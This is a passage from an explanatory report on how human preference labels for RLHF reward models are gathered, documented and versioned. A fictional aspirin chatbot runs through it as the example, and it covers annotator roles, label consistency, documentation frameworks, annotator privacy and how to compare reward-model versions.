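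*BeaverTails* (2023), a paper on a safety dataset, describes a stricter process. A quality-control team checked the work of 70 full-time annotators against the research team's standards and accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%. Over two months, agreement rose from between 60% and 70% to between 88% and 92%. That is a success if the aim is to extend the researchers' judgment to more data, but it is ambiguous evidence about harm, because the annotators may have become better at recognising harm or only at predicting what the researchers would call harm.

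Anthropic took another approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, chose them by the quality of their writing, and did not filter them by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne classes this as evidence. But when Bai and colleagues chose the workers, roughly 20 people were producing about 80% of the data. The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which would be a poor result for extension but is acceptable if the crowd was meant to be independent. On some 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This resembles Goldberg's finding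 that formulas beat the psychologists they imitated, although Bai and colleagues suspect that these comparisons were unrepresentative.

For the authority role, Coyne points to jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method models every annotator in a dataset and lets the developer choose which people or groups determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions. In judging toxic comments, for instance, a developer could give more jury seats to the groups that the comments target. This preserves dissent that a majority vote would erase. Jury learning fits the authority role imperfectly because the developer picks the jury, while Coyne's argument for authority depends on random or representative selection. The jurors' verdicts on new comments are also predictions, so they don't record decisions the jurors made.

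When a language model supplies the labels, people have the same roles but are one step removed from them. In Constitutional AI, the designers write principles and a model applies them. Coyne treats writing the principles as extension and applying them as closer to evidence, because the model draws on how people have used words like "harmful" in its training text. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to be representative selects the principles, and the model extends that group's judgment.

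### Combining the roles

Coyne thinks authority and extension can't be combined. Representatives have authority only if they are independent, and a company removes that independence when it screens them for agreement with its designers. Evidence and authority can coexist more easily. He borrows the philosopher David Estlund's example of a jury, whose verdict people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are randomly selected.

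Extension and evidence also usually conflict, because what the designers want and what is true are separate targets. The exception is a "nested" preference, such as wanting the assistant to give medically correct answers. Designers with that preference extend their judgment by hiring people who know medicine, even if they know little about the company.

Coyne names the ways a badly matched process can fail. *Self-defeat* happens when parts of the process undermine one another, as when a developer asks about community standards and then dismisses annotators who disagree with the staff. He finds minor cases in the published work, including Anthropic's Slack channel for crowdworkers, which he believes diluted their judgment with the researchers' own. But when Bai and colleagues introduce the channel, they say it was for checking on fair pay and letting workers report problems. His criticism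 would apply more clearly to the chat room where OpenAI's researchers answered questions about difficult cases, but those annotators were extending OpenAI's judgment, so answering their questions was good practice.

*Fragmentation* happens when the instructions leave the annotators' role unclear and annotators interpret it differently. OpenAI asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not specify whose standards to apply. One annotator might apply company policy and another their own sense of harm. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators agree so little, but he has not tested it.

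*Misattribution* happens when a company advertises one role for its raters but gives them another. For example, a company might announce that independent doctors shaped its assistant, even though it had dropped every doctor who disagreed with its medical lead. The doctors would then appear partly responsible for a bad answer, although the company had kept control throughout.

Coyne proposes splitting the labelling by subject. Experts would judge factual accuracy, with their labels treated as evidence, and tone would follow the company's wishes. A sample of the community would judge offensiveness, and a panel with authority would judge politically controversial questions. This would cost more. The developer would also still have to decide how much each set of labels should count, as Coyne acknowledges.

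### Physicians under a company guideline

Suppose that the ten aspirin annotators are physicians. To illustrate evidence about facts, Coyne uses the closely related question of whether a model's statement about medication dosage is correct. The physicians were hired for what they know, and the designers have no advantage over them.

The company's guideline complicates this because it asks about both clarity and fit with current clinical advice. Fit with clinical advice is a nested preference, so medical knowledge is the right qualification for judging it. Clarity is closer to style, where the company may reasonably insist on its own taste. A physician who picks A because it is medically better produces the same row of data as one who picks it because it reads well. Asking about clarity and clinical fit in separate questions would solve that problem.

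A physician who thinks the current advice is mistaken is harder to accommodate. Her label is evidence of what the advice is if she follows the guideline, and of what would be good for patients if she follows her own opinion. Either could be useful, but the company has to tell her which it wants. Coyne's scheme has no place for the medical body that issued the advice, because his annotators gain authority by representing the public and a professional body gets its standing in other ways. He set out to classify annotators, so the omission is not a flaw in his argument, but for health answers, someone who is neither designer nor annotator may have the best claim to overrule a label.

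A majority of physicians isn't automatically right. The usual argument for settling factual questions by majority vote is Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that the judges are independent and each more likely to be right than wrong. In a hypothetical panel of 11 physicians who each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because the company's guideline quotes outdated advice, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding more physicians would lower that further.

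### Does a label record a settled judgment?

All of these roles assume that annotators had a judgment to give. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that they always do. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and psychologists have found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

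Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, 136 of 683 such pairs had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, scores for requests with equivalent meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

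They then removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, which reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency shifts the totals in one direction. Part of the effect could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent annotators when hiring. It is still unknown whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

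Those are scores for single items, and choosing between two answers may be easier. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a direct test in which ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original choice | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
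| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

Evidence like this could help show which history produced the 70–30 aspirin split. People with firm preferences would all repeat their choices. If each person instead picks A 70% of the time, two choices match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, which is almost exactly the rate for the slight preferences. The similarity between the rates may be luck, since there were only 29 comparisons, and the test also counted a move to "about the same" as a failure to repeat. Still, many slight preferences in a dataset may be closer to weighted coin tosses than to settled opinions.

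Other judgments are more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point. Different annotators' ratings of meaning correlated at only 0.45, so people can be fairly consistent and still disagree with one another.

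Repeat tests compare annotators only with themselves, so a company can use them even where checking for agreement between annotators would be wrong. Coyne's scheme brings out this advantage, though he doesn't discuss it. But repeat tests can't detect fragmentation. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both pass.

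### Background and working conditions

Two recent studies disagree on whether an annotator's background changes the labels. One of them, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), reports that men rated model responses as 18% less toxic than women did, that conservatives rated them as 28% more sensitive than liberals did, and that Black participants rated them as 58% more sensitive than white participants did. These differences are large, but they don't necessarily change which of two responses a group prefers, because the group may rate both higher by the same amount.

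*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 people to choose between two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten people judging each scenario. They chose the action showing a given trait at consistent rates across all the demographic groups recorded. That task is closer to preference labelling, but an average over many scenarios can hide group differences that cancel out. A company that wants to know whether older annotators judge the aspirin answers differently would have to check its own labels.

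Working conditions could also change how the same person judges from one week to the next. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that sustained stress or repeated exposure to disturbing material may shift what annotators prefer. They plan a pilot study but report no measurements of annotators. Most of the evidence they cite for psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who rank answers.

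Their model adds the annotator's state, s, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = sigmoid(r(A, s) − r(B, s)).

The reward model isn't given the annotator's state, s, so it learns from an average over the states the annotators were in. Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing A by δ. The overall chance of A then rises by f × δ. If strain only makes people erratic, δ averages out to zero and more labels will fix the problem, but if it pushes people in one direction, the shift remains however many labels the company buys.

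In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 20% of labels come from strained annotators and δ is 15 percentage points. A pair that would have split evenly now splits 53 to 47 in favor of A, which gives a reward gap of 0.12. Policy training can enlarge this effect. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the odds of A rise by a factor of about 3.3 at the optimum, so if the reference model gave A half the time, the trained policy would give it 77% of the time. The inputs were chosen to show the mechanism, and nobody knows the real values.

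They also warn that a large number of annotators may be falsely reassuring. Suppose 1,000 people work in groups of 200 that share managers, schedules and material, and that judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Statistically, they count as only about 48 independent people. The correlation doesn't enlarge the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. No one has measured this correlation among annotators who compare answers.

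If the hypothesis is right, strained annotators favour replies that begin by acknowledging emotion, validate the user without conditions and delay practical advice. This preference should grow with exposure to disturbing material, and chatbots trained using these annotators' labels should respond this way mainly to distressed users. Testing the link with exposure requires individual annotators' histories, which companies keep private. If labels stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and guideline, that would count against the hypothesis.

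The planned pilot would compare three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. It would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable and can distinguish between kinds of prompts. It can't show that an annotator's state caused anything. GPT-4o, not human annotators, supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train the model.

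## What has to be kept alongside the model

Suppose that two years after the fictional aspirin company trained its reward model, a user complains that the chatbot told her to start taking aspirin daily. The staff who ran the labelling have left, so whoever investigates has to work from what they saved.

### What an investigator would need

The list below combines questions from four documentation frameworks with the problems seen so far in labels, guidelines and base models. None of the four frameworks covers the whole list.

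| What to keep | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| The prompt and both responses, in the order shown | What did the annotator compare, and could the order have swayed the choice? |
| The model that wrote each response | Do the labels cover the kind of answer the policy now produces? |
| Each annotator's label and its strength, before aggregation | Was the vote seven to three or ten to none? |
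| A stable pseudonym for each annotator | Did a few people supply most of the labels, and did they contradict themselves? |
| The annotator's qualification and role | Is the label medical evidence, company taste or a vote? |
| The date | Did the annotator judge before or after the medical advice changed? |
| The full text of the guideline in force | Did the annotator follow the instructions or depart from them? |
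| The annotator's stated reasons | Did A win on medical grounds or because it reads well? |
| Filtering and weighting steps, with the discarded rows | Did the annotators agree, or did the company remove those who didn't? |
| The base model | Could the score come from pretraining instead of the labels? |
| Training code, settings and data order | Could someone retrain the model and get the same scores? |
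| Any rules that turn the model's output into a reward | What reward did the policy actually receive? |
| Known limits | Which kinds of question did the annotators never judge? |

Some of these fields look trivial but can help explain odd patterns in the data later. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour whatever they read last. Recording which model wrote each response would help distinguish these explanations. Lambert mentions a related worry that, in conversations, people who judge replies to their own prompts may reward flattery, so the file should also show who wrote the prompt.

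An annotator's qualifications show an investigator what the annotator knew, but that knowledge does not always make the label more trustworthy. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan et al., 2022) cites research in which medical experts were more likely than other people to report wrongly that a text expressed a medical relation, because they already knew the relation was true and read it into the text. If the company's physicians approved an answer that never mentioned bleeding, they may have read it into the answer in the same way.

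Companies can also lose track of what happened to the labels after they were collected. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), by Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, notes that developers sometimes calibrate labels for differences between annotators, but don't always document or share how they decided to do so.

The rules around the model matter most when the judge writes text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats rubrics, prompts, aggregation methods, thresholds and normalisation schemes as parts of the reward function, and recommends documenting and versioning them with the model. If a generative model writes its own rubric for each answer, the developer should log those rubrics too where possible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, also covers the parser, the code that extracts an answer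 from generated text. Changing the parser can change the reward even when the model's weights stay the same, so the guide recommends logging the versions of the reward code and parser, and saving the generated text so that it can be rescored. If there is too much text to save, it suggests logging a sample.

### Four documentation frameworks

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Its questions cover a dataset from its purpose through collection and cleaning to maintenance. When Gebru and colleagues tried a draft on product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions, which had their own section. The researchers then spread those questions through the other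 sections.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a summary of a trained model's intended uses, performance and limits. One of its examples is a classifier for toxic comments. The initial version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Version 5 treated such terms more equitably, so a card written for the initial version would have been inaccurate for version 5.

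CrowdWorkSheets adds questions about annotators, and Reward Reports, a framework from reinforcement learning, adds questions about what a system optimises.

| | Datasheets | Model Cards | CrowdWorkSheets | Reward Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels | Did the creators save the raw data? | Left to the dataset's documentation | How do individual answers relate to the released labels? | No direct question |
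| Annotators | Who collected the data, and for what pay? | Left to the dataset's documentation | Selection, demographics and pay | No direct question |
| Guideline | Collection procedures | Left to the dataset's documentation | The precise instructions | No direct question |
| Filtering | Yes | Yes, where the developer can disclose it | Quality checks and aggregation | Yes |
| Reasons for each label | No | No | Only sources of disagreement | No |
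| Model and training | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change over time | Planned updates | Version, and how it differs from earlier ones | Conditions that would make labels outdated | Dated log of changes and motives |
| Consent and withdrawal | Consent, its revocation and retention limits | No | Can annotators withdraw their data? | No direct question |

*A comparison of the questions in each template. Developers can add more.*

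CrowdWorkSheets comes closest to what the aspirin company needs for its labels. Díaz and colleagues mention that annotations may depend on medical standards that later change. But all four frameworks describe a dataset or a system as a whole, so a completed worksheet could record that physicians worked under guidelines 2.1 and 2.2 between March and June without showing which guideline annotator 6 had read before choosing B. The company needs metadata on every row to show that. Gebru and colleagues say they don't intend datasheets to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains.

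### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers keep a document explaining what their system optimises and why, and revise it while the system is in use. The paper concludes that a series of Model Cards would not do the same job. A deployed system's effects change with use and with each update, and an update can undo earlier work to limit harm. A card doesn't explain why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would change their minds. The model may also change while the interface people use stays the same.

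The contrast is slightly exaggerated, because Mitchell and colleagues also want each release to have an updated model card and a note of how the version differs from earlier ones. Reward Reports add the reasons for a change and a later check on whether those reasons were right.

The template has six sections:

- **System details** gives the owner, a contact and the dates during which the reward applies.
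- **Optimization intent** gives the goal, the measures that feed the reward, known failures, and "oversight metrics" that the designers watch but leave out of the reward.
- **Institutional interface** covers the people affected and whether they can contest a decision.
- **Implementation** covers how the designers built the reward, how they measure its parts, and how data is filtered or discarded.
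- **Evaluation** covers tests before and after deployment, and how far the tests support conclusions about real use.
- **System maintenance** sets a date for the next review, lists events that should trigger an earlier one, and holds the change log.

Gilbert and colleagues call the change log the key difference from other documentation. Designers record what changed, when and why, and should also write down what they expect to happen. An invented entry for the aspirin company might read: "Guideline 2.2 replaces 2.1 because annotators were rewarding length. We expect shorter answers." If the next entry records that answers got longer, a later reader learns that the company misunderstood its reward model, which the reader couldn't learn from the guidelines alone.

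One worked example imagines a system that steers self-driving cars to smooth traffic at a Californian freeway exit. Its reward fits on one line:

reward = desired speed − |desired speed − actual speed| − 0.1 × (total shortfall in following gaps below one second).

Anyone can read that formula and object to the 0.1. A learned reward model has no such readable formula, so its documentation has to let readers trace it to the labels and the guideline. The template doesn't explicitly require either, though the company could choose to include them under "reward details".

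The main real example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. Gilbert and colleagues compiled the report from Meta's published material and correspondence with the designers. It describes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and the complaints a user could select, and gives reasons to doubt the feedback. Users reacted positively to only about 4% of the largest model's messages, so the reactions may reflect only exceptional replies. Paid crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes, but often gave different reasons. When users found a smaller version of the bot rude, crowdworkers were more likely to fault it for going off topic.

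Another question in the report is how Meta would weigh users' feedback against the paid labels from initial training, which Meta's published material did not explain. Two headings, on measurement details and engineering tricks, have no answer. Meta had not said how often it would retrain the model. According to the report, users had no direct way to contest an output beyond voting it down and leaving feedback. The example shows that outsiders can use the template to find gaps, but it barely tests the change log, which is supposed to set Reward Reports apart, because the log recorded no updates to BlenderBot 3 as of January 2023.

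There is no clear sign that any AI developer has since adopted the format. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* recommends it for RLHF, but all three of its authors had helped to create it. Lambert's section of *Deep RL Course documentation*, teaching material from the AI company Hugging Face, also endorses it. The Reward Reports team organised a workshop for people to try out and criticise the template. According to the project page, many questions remain about where it applies. Datasheets spread faster. Gebru and colleagues report that researchers published datasheets with their datasets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM began piloting them internally.

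### What public preference datasets preserve

HelpSteer2-Preference is unusually well documented. The vendor, Scale AI, sent each task to three to five annotators. Each annotator chose one of six scores, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or rejected both responses as invalid, and wrote a justification. Wang and colleagues also describe each filtering step and name the base model and loss functions for their reward models. Their description of the data collection omits who the annotators were and when they worked.

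The filtering shows why a developer should keep the original labels. For each task, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar scores. They removed the 10% of tasks where even those three scores were more than two points apart, and the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. They take the final figure as a sign of good reliability, but removing disagreement raises agreement however good or bad the labels are. Suppose five annotators score the aspirin pair 2, 2, 2, −2 and −2 (again invented). The three most similar scores are all 2, so the pair enters training as a clear preference, and the two negative scores are lost unless the developer has saved the originals.

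The written justifications did not improve the reward models. A model trained to write a justification followed by a verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for one trained to give only the verdict and 94.1 for the best model trained on numerical scores. A developer who cares only about the benchmark would have little reason to collect justifications. An investigator would value them more, because a justification such as "B is safer for someone at risk of bleeding" can be checked against medical evidence, unlike a score of −2.

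The public release of Anthropic's HH-RLHF leaves out much of the information available at collection. The labelling interface that Lambert reproduces let annotators grade the strength of a preference, rate the conversation and add notes. The public files contain pairs of conversations marked "chosen" and "rejected", which are enough to train a reward model, but they don't include the annotator, the date or the strength of the preference. In PRISM, researchers can tell which ratings came from the same participant, which allowed Ghafouri and colleagues to find people who contradicted themselves.

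### Annotators' privacy

The identifiers that make such checks possible also expose annotators. Labels on political or medical questions can reveal what a person believes, and a pseudonym does little to hide someone in a small group. If only one of the ten aspirin annotators is a cardiologist over 60, anyone who knows the team can identify her from a row with that description. The company can keep the key that links pseudonyms to names in a separate, restricted file, and publish demographic information only for the group as a whole.

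A dataset's creators can have well-meant goals that conflict. In a hypothetical case that Díaz and colleagues use to illustrate their worksheet, the creators ask for demographic information to compare disagreement between groups, but also take steps to prevent anyone from linking responses to that information. The comparison requires that link, at least temporarily. A workable promise would specify who may make the link, for what purpose, and when they must destroy it.

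Consent raises similar problems. An annotator who agreed to help train one chatbot may not have agreed to public release, or to an auditor reading her reasons years later. Gebru and colleagues ask whether people consented to the collection and use of their data, whether they can revoke that consent, and how the dataset's creators will enforce any limit on retention. In its terms for BlenderBot 3, Meta asked users to accept publication of their chats and to promise not to mention personal information, which left them much of the work of protecting privacy.

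A company can easily delete a label from the file, but it has to retrain the model to remove the label's effect. If annotator 6 withdraws, the aspirin vote becomes seven to two, which gives a fitted gap of ln(7/2), or about 1.25. Until the company retrains, the model still reflects all ten labels and a gap of 0.85. An auditor who later calculates 1.25 from the file would wrongly suspect a training error, so the company should log that it removed a row and when. But if it has already published the original seven-to-three result, the log entry reveals that the missing vote was for B. Leaving the pseudonym out of the entry prevents readers from learning whose vote it was.

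Someone with only the weights would learn much less about the annotators. As in the three aspirin histories, different groups of people can produce identical weights. This loss of information makes the weights a poor record, but it also gives annotators some protection. An attacker may still be able to guess whether a particular pair was in the training data, because a model may fit those examples better than new ones. This technique is called membership inference. A generative model trained on written justifications might also repeat an annotator's own words.

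### The case for keeping less

A company can't leak data it never stored, and close tracking may change the labels themselves. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had done work that was rejected or unpaid, and other research in which workers resolved unclear cases by guessing what the requester wanted. These workers have good reason to conform if they know the company can trace every label to them.

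How much this matters depends on the role the annotators play in Coyne's scheme. If they extend the company's own taste, the aim is conformity, and it may be enough to keep the majority label and the guideline, because the company can judge disputed pairs again. If they give medical evidence, keeping their pseudonyms, qualifications and reasons is worth some risk to privacy. Members of a representative panel have the best claim to something like a secret ballot, in which the company records who took part but not who chose what, although nobody could then test whether the same person answers consistently.

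Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to keep fewer records, because it mainly concerns what a company publishes. Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers may leave proprietary details out of a model card, but a company can still keep those details in a full internal record.

The guideline, the filtering code, the base model's name and the training settings identify none of the annotators, so privacy is no reason to discard them. The other fields can often be kept in a less precise form. "Licensed physician" can replace a specialty and a hospital, and a month can replace an exact time. If the guideline changed in the middle of March, "March" won't show which text the annotator had read, but a guideline version number on the row will, without revealing anything more about her.

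## What counts as a new version

Even if every row records a guideline version, someone investigating the aspirin complaint still has to find out which reward model trained the chatbot. Over two years, the company may have retrained the reward model on new labels, compressed it to save money and rewritten the guideline. Staff need a rule for deciding which of these changes produced a new version.

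Two reward models could count as the same if their weights are identical, if the same process produced them, or if they prefer the same answers. These tests can give different results.

The easiest way to compare weights is with a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file changes the string, so matching hashes mean, for practical purposes, identical files. Different hashes don't prove that the weights differ, because saving the same numbers in another file format also changes the hash.

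Comparing processes means comparing the data, guideline, base model, code and settings, which requires accurate records. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the records were wrong. A summary of an experiment that trained a language model to play Connect Four described a rule that gave negative weight to below-average results, but all 1,400 ratios in one set of training logs were positive. Anyone who rebuilt the process from the summary would have trained the model differently.

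To compare verdicts, the company runs both models on a fixed set of answer pairs and counts how often they give the same answer the higher score. This is the only test that measures behaviour, but it can't detect differences on questions outside the set.

### Hard cases

| Case | Same weights? | Same process? | Same verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained with another random seed | No | Yes, except for the seed | Mostly, on familiar kinds of data |
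| Quantised copy | No | Same training, then a conversion | Mostly, but less often on long texts |
| Old weights, new guideline | Yes | Same training, but a new standard for assessing it | Yes, if the model doesn't read the guideline |
| Retrained after relabelling one batch | No | No | Unknown until tested |

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the training pairs. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models that had similar accuracy on data like their training data but diverged on other data, especially when their base models came from pretraining runs with different seeds. The aspirin company would probably keep its base model, which should make the differences smaller. But the paper also found that a policy becomes highly tuned to the reward model that trains it, so a retrained reward model with the same accuracy can still produce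 a different chatbot.

Quantising a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory or computation. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) quantised three reward models and compared each with the original on 200 pairs of answers at four text lengths. The quantised models gave the higher score to the same answer as the originals 93.5% to 99% of the time. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, still ranked 94% of pairs the same way at the longest length, although its scores moved by an average of 2.3 points. For comparison, the scores of the two aspirin answers differ by 0.85.

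A new guideline can change which of a scalar reward model's scores are right, but it doesn't change the scores themselves, because the guideline isn't part of the model's input. Luan and colleagues had 9,954 stored scores that a language model had given to Connect Four moves, and then found errors in their own standard for a good move. Under the corrected standard, only 79.8% of the scores pointed in the right direction, and 556 of 3,444 avoidable mistakes had positive scores. In such a case the company can keep the model's version number and add a new assessment, for example "version 4, tested against guideline 2.2". A generative judge with the guideline in its prompt is different, because new wording can change its verdicts even if the weights stay the same.

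Relabelling one batch may also change how a reward model scores responses on other subjects. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that reward models trained on 1,000 pairs to prefer harmful responses also came to prefer harmful responses to general questions. A control trained the same way on a harmless preference about politeness did not. Correcting some aspirin labels is a much milder change than teaching a model to prefer harm, but the result is a reason to test other subjects as well as aspirin.

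A workable rule is to issue a new version number whenever the company changes anything that can alter a score, including the weights, the number format, a judge's prompt and the code that turns the judge's output into a reward. If the company relabels a batch without retraining the reward model, only the dataset gets a new version. Comparing verdicts from the old and new versions of a reward model shows how much the change matters.

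### Why scores from two versions are not comparable

Just as adding 100 to both aspirin scores made no difference to the fit, neither does adding an amount that differs from prompt to prompt. Let x be a prompt, y a response and c(x) any number that depends only on the prompt, and define a second reward model by

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

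The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this difference, so the two models give every preference the same probability and have the same loss on every label. The trained policy would also be the same at the optimum, because its odds depend only on this difference. Two training runs can therefore fit the labels equally well but end with different offsets for the same prompt.

This causes trouble when a company compares a score with a fixed threshold. Suppose the aspirin company shows an answer only if it scores at least 1, and otherwise tells the user to ask a doctor. Suppose also that the new version adds 2 to every score on the aspirin question and subtracts 1 from every score on a question about a sprained ankle.

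| Answer | Old score | Shown? | New score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, answer A | 0.85 | No | 2.85 | Yes |
| Aspirin, answer B | 0.00 | No | 2.00 | Yes |
| Ankle, answer C | 1.50 | Yes | 0.50 | No |
| Ankle, answer D | 0.40 | No | −0.60 | No |

The new version ranks the answers the same way as the old one, but three of the four decisions have changed. Both aspirin answers now pass, although they contradict each other.

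*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained its chatbot with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The chatbot received the safety score if the prompt had a safety tag or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. In Meta's tests, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe responses. Those percentages apply to one version of the safety model. Meta applied a sigmoid function to the model's raw outputs, so adding 1 to all of them would raise a score of 0.15 to about 0.32 without changing which responses the model prefers. A developer who replaces such a model therefore has to measure both percentages again and may need a new threshold.

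Language models used as judges show how much decisions can change between versions, although their scores don't come from Bradley–Terry training. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 placed 82% of a set of research papers on the "accept" side, while Claude Opus 5.5, given the same prompts, placed 12% of them there. Running each model again changed the decision on only one paper, so random variation can't explain the difference.

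Adding or subtracting one number from every new score corrects an offset only if the offset is the same for every prompt. A better method is to score a fixed reference answer for each prompt and use the difference:

relative score = r(x, y) − r(x, reference answer).

Subtracting the reference answer's score removes c(x), but someone has to write a reference answer for every prompt. The versions may also rate the reference answer differently relative to other answers, which subtraction can't correct.

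Other changes can't be undone by adjusting the scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. For Qwen and Gemma, the best straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores moved. The change from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 looks minor from the version numbers, but the new model gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments could have missed the failure.

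Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating a judge if its scores have only shifted, rescoring everything if the ranking has changed, and withholding the judge if it no longer separates good proposals from bad. They propose a test of about 200 calls to distinguish these cases. They set the test's thresholds after seeing some of their data, though the test later gave a matching diagnosis on two pairs of commercial models.

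### Comparing versions on 1,000 frozen pairs

The aspirin company can avoid the offset problem by comparing verdicts instead of scores. It sets aside 1,000 pairs with trusted labels, never trains on them, and gives the same pairs to every version. A verdict is right if it matches the label. The numbers in this comparison are invented.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 787 | 33 |
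| **Old version wrong** | 37 | 143 |

The old version is right on 820 pairs and the new one on 824, so accuracy rises from 82.0% to 82.4%. This small net gain comes from 70 changed verdicts, 37 to correct and 33 to wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 37 to 33 would occur about 72% of the time. The company therefore has no good evidence that the new version is more accurate overall.

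Sorting the flips by subject gives a different picture.

| Subject | Pairs | Flipped to correct | Flipped to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet and exercise | 400 | 22 | 4 | +4.5 points |
| Common symptoms | 350 | 12 | 8 | +1.1 points |
| Medicines and bleeding | 100 | 1 | 18 | −17 points |
| Finding a doctor | 150 | 2 | 3 | −0.7 points |

The new version is better on diet and much worse on medicines and bleeding. A split as uneven as 18 to 1 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. A release note that gave only the overall accuracy would leave out the change most likely to hurt someone, so release notes should list the flips by subject and link to the pairs.

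*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. It examines whether easily computed signals, such as a model's confidence or how much its output has changed, can predict these flips. It finds that no signal works everywhere, so the company has to run both versions and compare the results.

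A flip on a clear case deserves a reviewer's time more than one on a near-tie, which may mean little. Meta's safety model matched annotators' preferences on 94.3% of pairs where they rated one response "significantly better", but on only 55.3% of pairs where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure.

A generative judge can also give different results when the same version is run twice. Zhang and Yang measured this variation and compared it with the effect of updates. Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 changed 37% of the proposals in the top 30%, which was 12 percentage points more than repeat runs would have changed. Moving from Gemma 3 to 4 changed 39%, which was 35 points more. A scalar reward model doesn't generate text at random, so its repeat runs should differ much less.

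*One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a related precaution for world models, which predict how an environment will change. Its method runs each test under several configurations and keeps every verdict alongside the change in accuracy. A new failure is a reason to inspect the test, which may be faulty. The aspirin company could similarly show its judge each pair in both orders, and a doctor could check the labels on the 18 medicine pairs before anyone attributes a failure to the model.

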